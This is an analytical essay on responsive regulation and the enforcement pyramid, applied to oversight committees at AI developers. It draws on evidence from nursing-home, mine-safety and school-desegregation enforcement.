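Ayres and Braithwaite's best-known example of an enforcement pyramid has six levels. Most enforcement happens at the base, where the regulator tries to persuade the company to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter. After that come a civil penalty, a criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or suspension of the company's licence, and finally the permanent loss of the licence. The width of each level represents its share of all enforcement activity. They cared more about the pyramid's shape than about these particular sanctions, which they thought might suit workplace safety but not banking.

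The regulator begins at the base of the pyramid, even with a company it has reason to distrust, by explaining what is wrong and allowing time to correct it. If the company refuses or stalls, the regulator moves up a level and warns that it will move up again if the company still does not comply. Once the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down and treats it as trustworthy again, which gives the company a reason to reform.

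Suppose OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee learned that the tests of a new model had left out one kind of cyberattack. Under an enforcement pyramid, the committee would first ask for the missing tests, then require them by a certain date, then delay the release. It would halt the release only if the company still refused. If the company ran the tests after receiving the deadline, the committee would go back to asking first the next time.

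One reason to try persuasion first is that punishment takes more resources. Braithwaite wrote that an inspectorate that punishes first will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment can also insult people who meant to comply, and companies that resent a regulator teach one another how to resist it. They look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and everyone loses sight of the larger problem. Persuasion is especially important in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, as it does in AI.

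Friendly inspectors also learn more than hostile ones. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, managers would take a friendly inspector aside, describe a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and point to the files that proved it. This may be the best reason for an overseer of AI developers to start gently, because it depends on the developers' staff for most of what it knows.

Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that a regulator could sort companies into good and bad beforehand, because the same executive may think mainly of profit one month and of legal duty the next. They cited Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat of punishment for the dishonest 5% was credible. These are one official's impressions, but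 they explain why a regulator that mostly persuades still needs to be able to punish.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid for whole industries. A government would first let an industry regulate itself. If that failed, the government would enforce rules that companies had written for themselves, then impose its own rules with punishment at officials' discretion, and finally make punishment automatic. They compared automatic punishment to an army burning the bridges behind it to show its enemy that it can't retreat.

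### The game behind it

The game theory behind the enforcement pyramid comes from the political scientist John Scholz, who in 1984 treated regulation as a prisoner's dilemma. Braithwaite explains Scholz's model in the 1989 seminar paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In Scholz's version, the company can comply or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or strict.

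Suppose a company gets 3 points from each dealing when it complies with a flexible regulator. It gets 5 if it evades a flexible regulator, 1 if it evades a strict one, and 0 if it complies with a strict one. In a single dealing, the company gets more points by evading, whether the regulator is flexible or strict.

Scholz's regulator plays tit-for-tat, which means it cooperates first and then copies the company's previous move. A company that evades once gains 2 points but faces a strict regulator at the next dealing. To restore cooperation, it has to comply while the regulator is strict, and it loses the 3 points it would otherwise have received. A single evasion therefore loses the company points on average if the chance of another dealing is above two in three. In computer tournaments, the political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that tit-for-tat did well against far more sophisticated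 strategies.

Braithwaite recommended the same strategy but made different assumptions about motives. Scholz assumed that companies care only about money, while Braithwaite thought many executives want to obey the law and that needless punishment weakens this wish. Forgiveness makes cooperation profitable in Scholz's model, whereas Braithwaite thought it builds a lasting commitment to comply. A regulator can follow the strategy without knowing which account is right. But agreement between two theories is not evidence that the strategy works, and Braithwaite noted that the two sides implicitly have equal power in Scholz's model. That was not true for OpenAI's board in 2023, which found that the staff and investors on the other side had more power than it did.

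### Why the pyramid needs a middle and a top

Tit-for-tat gives a regulator only two options, cooperating and punishing. Braithwaite wanted more options because a regulator whose only sanction is drastic often cannot use it. His example was the power to take a television station off the air. Using that power is politically and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offences, so the regulator's demand to "cooperate or else" has little credibility.

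Ayres and Braithwaite illustrated the problem with five offences of increasing seriousness and a law with only two punishments, which suit the third and fourth offences. The two mildest offences go unpunished because either punishment would seem excessive. The punishment for the worst offence seems too light, so a bold company might find committing it profitable. To cover all five, the regulator needs three more punishments, one of them harsher than any it has.

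The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose halting a release would cost the developer 100, but the developer sees only a 2% chance that the overseer would halt it over a moderate fault. The expected cost of leaving the fault alone is 2, so the developer won't spend 5 on correcting it. If the overseer can also impose a delay that costs the developer 10, and the developer sees a 60% chance of that, the expected cost rises to 8 and correcting the fault becomes worthwhile.

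The delay deters the developer only if the developer would obey the order. If refusing had no consequences, it would release the model anyway. But if refusing raised the chance of a halt to 50%, the expected loss from refusing would be 50, and the developer would accept the delay. The threat of a halt thus supports the milder order even if the overseer never uses it. On this theory, an overseer that traded its veto for smaller tools would weaken those tools.

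An overseer unwilling to halt a release over a moderate fault would still do so if the developer refused to delay, because the refusal is new evidence. It suggests that the developer has something to hide or will not take other risks seriously. It also makes a halt easier to defend to staff and investors, who can see that the overseer tried something milder first. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly thought that patient escalation, with plenty of warning, would earn a regulator a reputation for being fair as well as tough.

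The earlier finding that a fix can replace a veto assumed a single decision. But if the developer can defy an order for a fix and the overseer can respond, the smaller tool may make the veto more usable later. Whether fixes do more to replace the veto or to make it more usable depends on how often developers defy small orders, and there is no public record of this for AI.

A pyramid of rising penalties also discourages stalling. Ayres and Braithwaite drew on a finding by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin that companies often gain by negotiating instead of complying at once, because negotiating at least postpones the expense. Escalation removes that gain if each delay brings a heavier penalty. An AI overseer has less need for escalation before a release, because stalling keeps the developer's own model off the market. After the release the incentive reverses, because the developer earns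 money each week it puts off a correction.

#### Powerful agencies that speak softly

The claim that a severe top sanction makes persuasion work came partly from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky. One group of agencies had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank could take over other banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on rigs. Drug regulators could keep a product off the market after its maker had spent heavily on developing it, a power very close to a veto over an AI release. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that the harsher the top sanction, the more a regulator can achieve by persuasion.

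They acknowledged that their data could not measure how effective the agencies were. An agency may seldom use its powers because nobody dares to defy it, or because it is too timid to act. Their treatment of broadcasting shows the difficulty. They gave taking a television station off the air as their example of a threat that nobody believes, yet they also classed the tribunal that could revoke broadcasters' licences as one of the benign big guns. The tribunal also had the lesser power of criminal prosecution, but agencies in this group hardly ever prosecuted.

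In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a pyramid with a large gap above the warning level a "broken pyramid", which he thinks may be no better than having no formal sanctions, and arguably worse. By this standard, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a broken pyramid. The Trust can advise the company and ask for information at the base, and it can replace directors at the top, but it has almost no powers in between.

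Publicity could fill part of the gap. Scott describes British bodies, including the prisons inspectorate and the National Audit Office, that had no formal power to punish the public bodies they watched. They gave advice, then warnings, and then used the news media to shame those that did not comply. The trustees' commentary in Anthropic's public benefit report could serve the same purpose, although Scott regards such pyramids as improvisations, not models to copy.

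OpenAI's SSC is better equipped on paper, with levels that run from requesting data to requiring mitigation to ordering a halt. But there is no public record of it moving from one level to the next. In his testimony, Kolter did not say whether any of the committee's requests for information or for a delay followed a refusal.

One of the pyramid's middle levels might suit a committee without its own staff. Ayres and Braithwaite noted that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had persuaded companies such as Gulf Oil to pay independent lawyers to investigate them and publish the results. The companies cooperated in their own punishment because the alternative was worse, and the agency saved its resources for other cases.

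### What the tests found

Few researchers have tested the whole theory of responsive regulation. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked whether businesses that had faced enforcement thought the regulator responded to their conduct. The study was part of a Melbourne Law School project on the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. They measured how firms perceived the agency's reactions and counter-reactions throughout an investigation, and compared the tit-for-tat version of the theory with the restorative justice version, in which the regulator uses dialogue to repair harm and encourage responsibility.

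They found little evidence that tit-for-tat happened at all. Where it did, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behavior and none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes and none on behavior. The results are better evidence of how rarely a regulator follows the strategy than of what would happen if it did. Firms may also have misread the agency, since an official who eases enforcement in response to cooperation can look to them like one who has lost interest.

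Public debate about the same commission repeated the dispute that Ayres and Braithwaite had hoped to end. Its former chair, Allan Fels, used the news media aggressively to promote tough enforcement, and people disagreed sharply about whether this was desirable or effective. Parker and Nielsen argue in *The Fels Effect* that each side relied on a one-dimensional theory. One side thought a regulator should confront companies and deter them, and the other thought it should work with them and trust most of them to comply willingly.

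*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. It sorted the studies into four groups: changes in the law, punishment, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several treatments. Of the single treatments, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that effect was not consistent across types of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

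Braithwaite lists this review on his website among the evidence that responsive regulation is effective. The review supports giving a regulator several tools. But a study can count as testing a combination of tools even if the regulator did not start gently and escalate in response to defiance, so the result provides little evidence about the order in which to use them. It also does not isolate the effect of holding a drastic sanction in reserve.

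The positive result also warrants caution. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by much the same team, drew on 265 eligible studies but had enough data to calculate average effects for only 19 of 40 possible treatment categories. Most of these averages suggested deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some treatments seemed to increase offending. Less rigorous studies tended to report better results. Regulatory policy had a consistent effect only on individuals, whereas the later review found its significant effect for companies.

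The research organization 3ie, which maps evidence for policymakers, has low confidence in the 2016 review by Schell-Busey and colleagues and high confidence in the less encouraging 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues. Together, the reviews offer moderate support for using a mixture of tools but almost no direct test of the pyramid.

### Critics and replies

A regulator can respond only to conduct it detects, and the enforcement pyramid gives officials much less guidance on finding breaches than on responding to them. Baldwin and Black (2008) give the example of English fisheries in *Really Responsive Regulation*. Boats move around and can land fish at many places, and inspectors can check only a very small proportion of them. The quota system depends on fishers' reports of their own catches, which are often false, and nobody can tell how many breaches go undetected.

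Ayres and Braithwaite offer a partial answer, which is that friendly inspectors receive tips. They also proposed giving public interest groups a formal role in regulation and access to information. Both would help an AI overseer, but neither would have revealed the warnings that OpenAI's staff misjudged before the attack on Hugging Face, because people cannot report a danger they have not recognized.

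Baldwin and Black also doubt that companies respond to regulators as consistently as the theory requires, because competition or industry culture may matter far more to a company than anything a regulator does. Starting with advice wastes time if most offenders are unlikely to listen. Braithwaite later accepted some of this criticism. In his later work, the regulator still starts with negotiation, but then continues dialogue with well-meaning companies, uses deterrence against calculating ones, and removes incompetent or irrational ones from the market.

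The revised version is more realistic but harder to use, because the regulator now has to judge motives. AI executives' motives are likely to be mixed. They may sincerely fear a dangerous model and also believe they must release it before a rival does. Dialogue can appeal to that fear, but it doesn't stop the rival from releasing first.

Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, describes a problem that even a regulator who uses the theory skilfully can face. A regulator can escape Coffee's deterrence trap by combining modest penalties with a moral message that the conduct was wrong, but the message works only if society broadly agrees. Australian cartel enforcement lacked that support, and businesses tended to see the moral criticism as unfair. Large companies that see it this way may lobby to weaken the regulator, and most regulators will then enforce the law softly to avoid the conflict.

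An AI overseer could have the same problem if the developer's staff and investors thought its concerns were exaggerated. Smaller tools might even make the problem worse by giving the overseer an easy way to avoid confrontation. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where the law matches people's sense of right and wrong, and that regulators need the capacity to bring the two closer together. For a safety committee, this would mean persuading employees that a standard is reasonable before a dispute over a particular model begins.

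Officials also find it hard to escalate gradually. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, attributes some of the pyramid's popularity to officials liking a theory that supports their professional discretion. Scholars liked it because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without raising larger political questions about capitalism. These motives could explain why so many people adopted the theory on such limited evidence, though they do not make it wrong. Braithwaite now describes listening flexibly to the people involved as more fundamental than the pyramid. This answers the complaint that real cases do not move neatly from level to level, but it makes the theory harder to test.

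Some regulators have reversed the order. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes officials who enforced new energy efficiency requirements strictly at first, then became more flexible once they knew how companies behaved and planned to comply. An AI overseer could do the same with a new type of model, requiring long reviews at first and shortening them as the developer built a good record. This would sacrifice some early goodwill, but the overseer would be cautious when it knew least.

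Lawyers also object that the theory is unfair. Baldwin and Black report that Karen Yeung criticized it for basing the response on a company's cooperation instead of the seriousness of its breach. A polite company could get a warning for causing great harm, while a stubborn one is punished for something trivial. Scott replies that regulators can make their decisions more predictable by publishing their enforcement policies. But predictability is not enough when an AI model is dangerous. A cooperative developer's model can be just as dangerous as a defiant one's, so the overseer has to be ready to stop either.

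Braithwaite has himself limited the claim that a harsher last resort makes persuasion more effective. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (Braithwaite 2014) considers research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues on resistance to governments. They found that nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that having a violent wing made a nonviolent movement less effective. If the claim always held, the violent wing should have helped. Braithwaite concluded that the claim fails as a general theory because violence at the top of the pyramid can be counterproductive, though he did not rule out violence altogether.

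Vetoes and dismissals are not violent, so his finding does not apply to them directly. But as last resorts, they could provoke a similar backlash if they unite people who might otherwise have supported the overseer. Murati, for example, distrusted Altman but backed his return after he was dismissed. Halting one model would threaten far fewer people than that dismissal did, so it is a better candidate for the top of a pyramid.

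### The theory in AI governance

Writers on AI have cited Ayres and Braithwaite since at least *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), but have mostly used only parts of their theory. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed a public authority that could name and shame developers or fine them, and pointed out that all such measures depend on adequate information. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) recommends Baldwin and Black's wider list of tasks, which usefully starts with detecting breaches and continues with developing responses, enforcing them, assessing the results and modifying the approach.

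*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that even a good system for managing AI can only reduce risk, not eliminate it, so regulators find it difficult to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic would leave it unused in such cases, which supports having milder measures. However, *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, warns of "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt review procedures and paperwork without changing what they do. A regulator that moves to milder measures when it sees such procedures would be rewarding the procedures rather than any change in conduct. The review also reports that companies have built up their internal governance in anticipation of regulation, before it was enforced.

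*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of the market for AI models, includes something like a pyramid. Each month a simulated regulator can do nothing, ask for voluntary commitments, publish an advisory, require disclosure, order an audit, impose a fine or open an emergency investigation. In one version it must wait between uses of the same measure, from three months for voluntary commitments to ten for fines. None of these options stops a release. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect the milder measures to work less well without that power, and the waiting periods would make it hard to respond to repeated defiance. Adding a power to halt releases and comparing the results would be an easy, if artificial, test of their claim.

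### Whether the conditions hold at an AI developer

Tit-for-tat works only if the two sides expect to meet again. A committee that reviews releases can easily expect this, since a new model usually follows within months. It is harder to expect with rare decisions such as a corporate restructuring, which may be over before the overseer can respond to bad faith. The overseer must also expect to keep its position. A developer that thinks it can have a committee member replaced within the year has less reason to worry about the next review.

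The overseer must also be able to observe what the developer does, and the comparison with ordinary regulation is weakest on this point. In the example of Scholz's game, the company gained 2 points by evading once and lost 3 at the next dealing. If there is a 90% chance of another dealing, the threat of that loss deters evasion only if the regulator detects at least 74% of evasions. A committee that depends on the company's own reports may well detect fewer. It may also mistake an honest error for evasion and escalate against a developer that was trying to comply.

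Escalation takes time. Before a release, the overseer usually has some time because it can hold the model back while escalating. Baldwin and Black note that regulators of potentially catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the top of the pyramid, and some AI failures would leave no time for warnings. Even when harm is slower, the overseer has to learn of the problem early enough to escalate, and OpenAI itself was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own models.

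The last condition is that the enforcer be independent enough to escalate even when doing so is unpleasant. Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about public agencies, whose inspectors do not sit on the boards of the companies they inspect. Most of the SSC's members in late 2025 were also directors of the company, so they would bear some of the consequences of each escalation. Such a committee might often use the mildest measures, at the base of the pyramid, but never escalate beyond them.

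Ayres and Braithwaite worried that even public agencies could be captured, so they wanted a third party, such as a union or a consumer group, to take part in regulation and press an agency that had become too friendly with the companies it regulated. At OpenAI, an attorney general or an outside safety group might play this role. It would need to see what the committee asked for and how the company answered, but those exchanges are currently confidential.

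## Regulators that had only one drastic sanction

For about twenty years, the US government had little more than one drastic sanction to use against failing nursing homes, which is close to the situation that worried Ayres and Braithwaite. Congress then gave officials a range of smaller penalties, so nursing homes are a good test of whether such penalties solve the problem. US powers over dangerous mines and segregated schools show what else affects whether officials use a drastic sanction.

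### Nursing homes before 1987

American nursing homes receive much of their income from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs for older people and people with low incomes. State inspectors check the homes against federal standards. Before 1987, essentially the only penalty federal rules allowed for a home that failed was ending its contract and its payments. In 1981 Congress authorized a milder penalty, stopping payments for new residents, but the rules needed to apply it were still not in force in October 1985.

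In 1986, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, found that states rarely ended contracts, because doing so would in effect close the home and force its residents to move (National Academies, *Enforcing Compliance with Federal Standards*). Federal officials recorded 159 terminations between 1980 and 1984. States reported 129 in 1983 alone, so the federal count may be too low, but even 129 in a year is less than 1% of the roughly 15,000 homes. Regulators in the six states the committee studied closely said 10% to 15% of their homes were constantly moving in and out of compliance.

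Nursing homes that repeatedly fell in and out of compliance were known as "yo-yo" or "roller-coaster" homes. A home that failed an inspection submitted a plan of correction and kept its contract if it carried out the plan within 60 to 90 days, whatever its history. It could then let standards slip until the next annual inspection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found the same problem across the country. According to its *Medicare and Medicaid* (1987), 41% of skilled nursing homes failed at least one of the requirements that mattered most for health and safety in three consecutive inspections. GAO also followed up 26 inspections that had found faults serious enough to end a contract. Only three led to termination, and two of those homes were back in Medicaid within 76 days.

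As with Coffee's corporate fines, officials held back because the sanction would hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and the homes could rely on the officials' reluctance.

But the committee also found causes that had little to do with the size of the penalty. Federal policy had favored helping homes over punishing them since Medicare began. Nearly 6,000 homes applied to join, but by July 1967 only 740 fully met the standards. The government admitted another 3,210 that were in "substantial compliance", because strict enforcement would have left many patients without care. Inspectors who had trained as nurses or social workers tended to be lenient. Only 20 of 47 states had written guidelines on when to take formal action, and only 15 had lawyers assigned to enforcement. A home that appealed could stay open for months or years, and courts often ruled in its favor if it had corrected its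 faults by the hearing.

Many states also had smaller penalties under their own licensing laws, and the committee surveyed how often they used them in 1983.

| Penalty under state law | States that had it | States that reported using it | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 26 | 13 | 900 |
| Conditional or provisional license | 35 | 14 | 268 |
| Ban on all new admissions | 32 | 15 | 96 |
| Court-appointed receiver to run the home | 21 | 8 | 12 |
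| Loss of license | 44 | 15 | 59 |

States fined homes about fifteen times as often as they took away licenses, as the argument predicts. But half of the states that could fine homes reported no fines, and 13 states took 85% of all enforcement actions that year. States with more kinds of penalty used penalties more, and so did states whose inspection agencies had more money and special training in enforcement. The committee could not tell whether more resources led to more enforcement, or whether states that already favored enforcement had supplied both the money and the legal powers.

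A smaller penalty could work well if officials could apply it quickly. The federal office in New York, acting under a court order, banned new admissions at some homes and reported that this made them comply. Current residents could stay, and the longer a home took to comply, the more money it lost. By contrast, the payment penalty that Congress authorized in 1981 required a formal hearing before it took effect, so it would have been slower to use than termination.

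### What the smaller penalties changed

The reform law of December 1987 created intermediate sanctions, including fines, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy (2025). It also raised standards of care and required unannounced inspections by trained teams. A sharp improvement in care would therefore have been hard to attribute to any one part of the law.

Enforcement remained weak. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (1999) reported that inspectors still cited a quarter of all homes for faults that had harmed residents or could have caused death or serious injury. GAO attributed the little progress made to how officials applied the new sanctions, not to a lack of tools, and found that repeated violations had few consequences. According to GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2007), homes had a grace period to correct their faults, and officials often withdrew a sanction before it took effect.

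The government responded by requiring immediate sanctions for homes that repeatedly harmed residents. In 2007 GAO told Congress that this policy was complex and appeared to have brought only temporary compliance at some homes with a history of violations. Fines were also low. GAO found that the median fine was between $350 and $500 a day, although the law allowed $3,000, and that homes did not have to pay until they had exhausted their appeals, according to the medical news site MDedge.

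Suppose a nursing home saves $200 a day by leaving a nursing post empty. Inspectors come once a year, and the home takes 30 days to fill the post after they find the fault, then keeps it filled for 65 days. The post is empty for 300 days a year, which saves the home $60,000. With a grace period the home pays no penalty, and a fine of $500 a day for the 30 days takes back only $15,000. At $3,000 a day the fine would be $90,000, and the home would lose money by leaving the post empty. Officials could have set fines high enough to change the home's decision, but they set them too low.

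GAO also found that federal inspectors continued to identify serious problems in nursing homes that state inspectors had missed. About two decades after its early reports on the homes, GAO looked back on more than 20 reports in which it had described shortcomings in care and oversight.

The smaller penalties may still have done some good, since nobody knows how these homes would have behaved without them. But homes kept moving in and out of compliance, the main problem the Institute of Medicine had hoped the penalties would fix.

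### A mine safety power that went unused for 33 years

In 1976, explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine for serious violations, which its operator corrected and then let recur. *Pattern of Violations* (2013), by the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration, describes how the disaster led Congress to include a new power in the Mine Act of 1977. The agency inspects mines, and if it finds a pattern of serious violations at one, it can send the operator a pattern notice. Each further serious violation then brings an order withdrawing miners from the affected area until the operator corrects the fault.

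The agency did not apply this power in full to any mine until April 2011. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010), the agency had previously issued only one notice, in 2008. It did not enforce that notice, because the independent commission that hears mining appeals changed some of the citations behind it.

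A lack of milder sanctions cannot explain the delay, because MSHA could already fine operators and close dangerous areas. In 2009 its inspectors issued more than 175,000 citations and orders at some 14,000 mines, with about $141 million in fines. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect so many milder steps to make the drastic sanction easier to use, but they did not have that effect for three decades.

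The inspector general's auditors mainly blamed a lack of leadership and priority under successive administrations. MSHA took 13 years to write rules for the power while mine operators and unions argued over them. For the next 17 years it left the annual review to its district offices, which never issued a notice.

The severity of the sanction still led MSHA to write rules that demanded more proof. The agency decided to warn a mine before issuing a notice, and to count only violations that the operator could no longer contest. The law required neither rule. MSHA justified them by the severity of the sanction and "the extraordinary nature of the pattern notice". When the auditors reran a 2010 screening without the second rule, the number of mines that qualified rose from 16 to 91.

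Between 2007 and 2009 a new computer screening identified 89 mines. To save staff time, managers had capped the number of mines each office could take on, so they removed 10 from the list. They removed another 11 for other reasons, such as recent improvement, and warned the remaining 68. District managers recommended notices for nine of these, but none of the recommendations led to enforcement. In three cases the department's lawyers, who expected the operators to sue, had caused officials to downgrade the violations.

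In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) then discovered that a programming error had kept the mine off its latest list of mines to warn.

#### What the warnings achieved

The power seems to have had some influence even while unused. MSHA expected a warned mine to cut its rate of serious violations by 30% or to the national average. By the next full inspection, 61 of the 65 warned mines that the agency tracked had done so. The auditors also examined eight of the mines that managers had left out to save staff time, and only three had met the same target.

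Mines with unusually bad records tend to improve somewhat even without a warning, so the comparison with the unwarned mines is valuable. But there were only eight unwarned mines, and managers may have chosen not to warn the ones that worried them least. A warning also brought a meeting with officials and a closely watched inspection, which could have changed an operator's behavior without fear of withdrawal orders. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that operators took the power to issue those orders seriously before it had ever been used.

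Some of the improvement did not last. MSHA found that 13 of the 62 operators it had warned did badly enough over about two years to qualify for another warning.

#### After the first use

MSHA reinspected ten mines and chose two, one in Kentucky and one in West Virginia, as the first to face the full power. Occupational Health & Safety's *Two Coal Mines Receive POV Notices* (2011) reports that they were the only two whose rates of serious violations had risen. In 2013 the agency abolished the warning stage and stopped waiting for violations to become final. Operators could instead use an online tool to check their standing against published criteria. Some objected that the warnings had worked and that MSHA already had enough graduated powers.

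Safety records improved after 2010. The Department of Labor's June 2016 news release, *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows*, reports that 51 mines met the screening criteria in 2010 and none did by June 2016. At mines that went through the process, serious violations had fallen by 66% and lost-time injuries by 55%. MSHA issued seven notices between the start of the reforms and August 2015.

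These are the agency's own figures, and mines chosen for bad records would probably have improved anyway. Comparing the worst mines in different years is more convincing because it does not follow the same mines over time. The 12 worst in the 2010 screening had a total of 2,050 serious violations, and the 12 worst in 2014 had 857, according to the Department of Labor. But MSHA had toughened its enforcement generally after Upper Big Branch, and AP reported that the National Mining Association credited the industry's own safety program. Much of the improvement also came before the 2013 rule could have had any effect.

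The power turned out to be less drastic than MSHA's long caution implied. In January 2025 the Department of Labor reported that two Louisiana operations were still under pattern notices from 2022 and 2023. Inspectors had issued 96 withdrawal orders at one and 106 at the other. Each order applied only to the area with the fault, so a notice worked more like a long series of partial closures than a single shutdown. The figures also suggest that using a drastic power may not reform a company. A notice ends if MSHA finds no serious violation in a full inspection of the mine or issues no withdrawal order within 90 days, and neither operation had met either condition.

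MSHA also kept discretion over whether to issue a notice. In 2024 a West Virginia mine met the criteria, but the Department of Labor said a notice was not warranted once the agency had considered mitigating circumstances.

By October 2026, MSHA had issued no new pattern of violations notices for three years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026). gHale's *No Mine Operators have Pattern of Violations* (2026) reports that none of the 12,000 mining operations met the criteria in the year to September. Operators may have become safer, but the screening counts only violations that inspectors find, so weaker inspection could also reduce the number of qualifying mines. The law firm Ogletree reports that MSHA failed to complete an estimated 1,589 mandatory inspections between 2018 and 2021 while claiming to have done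 nearly all of them. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), an advocacy report, describes more recent understaffing and funding cuts at the agency.

### Cutting off money to segregated schools and hospitals

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed federal agencies to cut off funding to recipients that discriminated by race. The threat became much more serious for schools in 1965, when Congress greatly increased federal aid to districts with many poor children. Federal officials required Southern districts to submit desegregation plans and ended payments to some that refused.

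In 1964, ten years after the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional, very few Black children in the South attended school with white children. Far more did by the end of the decade. The courts deserve part of the credit, because by then they were also demanding faster change, and a district that lost a lawsuit had to desegregate whether or not it wanted federal money. But officials did use their drastic power to cut off that money, and it helped bring about one of the largest changes in American education, a result we would not expect from the argument about drastic powers.

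The same approach worked in health care. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) credits conditions on Medicare and Medicaid money with helping to desegregate Southern hospitals. In the same years, the government admitted to Medicare thousands of nursing homes that did not fully meet its standards of care. It could refuse Medicare money in both cases, so the severity of the sanction cannot explain why it was firm about segregation but lenient about nursing home quality.

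One likely reason is political commitment, since the Johnson administration had made civil rights a priority. Another is that threats work best when compliance is easy. A hospital could end segregation by deciding to, whereas a poor nursing home might need staff and equipment that it could not quickly obtain. Timing probably helped too, because hospitals had to comply before they received Medicare money, and withholding a new benefit is easier than taking away one that patients already depend on.

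Federal officials later became much less willing to cut off school funds. In 1969 the Nixon administration shifted its emphasis to lawsuits, which could force a district to desegregate without taking money from its pupils. Pasachoff (2014), in *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes*, describes a longstanding reluctance among federal agencies to cut off grants of any kind. The sanction had not become more severe since the 1960s, so something else must explain at least part of the decline in officials' willingness to use it.

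Pasachoff argues that agencies should threaten to cut off funds more often. Scholars usually defend the agencies' reluctance with four arguments. One is that a cut-off hurts the people the grant is meant to help, a worry the Institute of Medicine also found among nursing home regulators. This is a much stronger objection to cutting off funds than to threatening to do so, because pupils lose nothing if their school district complies. But some district will eventually test the threat, and the agency then has to hurt that district's pupils or lose credibility with all the other districts. Another argument is that the federal government should be slow to take money from states and local governments, but this does not apply to overseeing a private AI company.

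Reluctance to use a drastic power prevents legitimate use, but it also protects against abuse. A government willing to use such a power may also use it for purposes that many people oppose. In *Ending the “Woke” Wars*, Hills (2026) groups President Trump's orders against "illegal DEI" with earlier controversial civil rights demands that presidents attached to federal money, including Nixon's demand that contractors practice affirmative action. He notes that these demands were often vague and could burden recipients' freedom of expression.

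### Tools, will, staff and information

Of these cases, mining best separates the effect of milder sanctions from that of political will. MSHA had fines and closure orders both before and after 2010, and it began to use the pattern power without gaining any new milder one. Instead, public pressure grew after 29 deaths, leaders gave the power higher priority, and the rules that had restricted it changed.

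Congress gave nursing home regulators milder penalties, but officials remained reluctant to impose them. They let homes escape penalties by making short-lived corrections, and they set fines near the bottom of the permitted range. Milder penalties were not enough to produce firm enforcement, and the desegregation of schools and hospitals suggests that they are not always necessary for it either.

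However, regulators' willingness to act depends partly on the sanctions available to them. MSHA's officials restricted their own power because they considered it severe, and state officials hesitated to move frail residents out of nursing homes. A milder sanction could have reduced that reluctance. Fear of harming bystanders probably deterred nursing home regulators more than mine regulators, because withdrawal orders leave most of a mine open and take workers away from a hazard.

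Staffing also limited enforcement, since the cap on each office's workload was the most common reason that mines on the screening list did not get a warning. This matters for AI oversight because milder measures can require more work than drastic ones. Officials who end a contract have one large dispute, but officials who order corrections must check that the company makes them and check again later for relapses. MSHA did not verify that the warned mines had carried out their correction plans, and mines gained extra time by submitting even a thin plan.

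The agency also imposed more than $1 billion in fines, its ordinary penalty, between 2000 and 2017 without evaluating whether they deterred unsafe mining, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *MSHA Did Not Evaluate Whether Civil Monetary Penalties Effectively Deterred Unsafe Mine Operations* (2019).

Poor information weakened large and small sanctions alike. State inspectors overlooked serious faults in nursing homes, and the programming error kept Upper Big Branch off MSHA's list. Segregation was much easier to observe because officials could count the Black and white pupils in each school. Dangerous behavior in an AI model is harder to detect, so the school funding cut-offs are a poor guide to what an AI overseer could achieve by determination alone.

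### Thousands of sites and one company

A public agency that oversees thousands of sites can punish one to deter the others. MSHA put only seven mines on notice in the first years after its reforms, but every other operator could see what had happened to them. OpenAI's SSC oversees only one company, so it cannot shut one down to warn others. But it oversees a series of releases, and holding back one model could show managers how it might treat the next.

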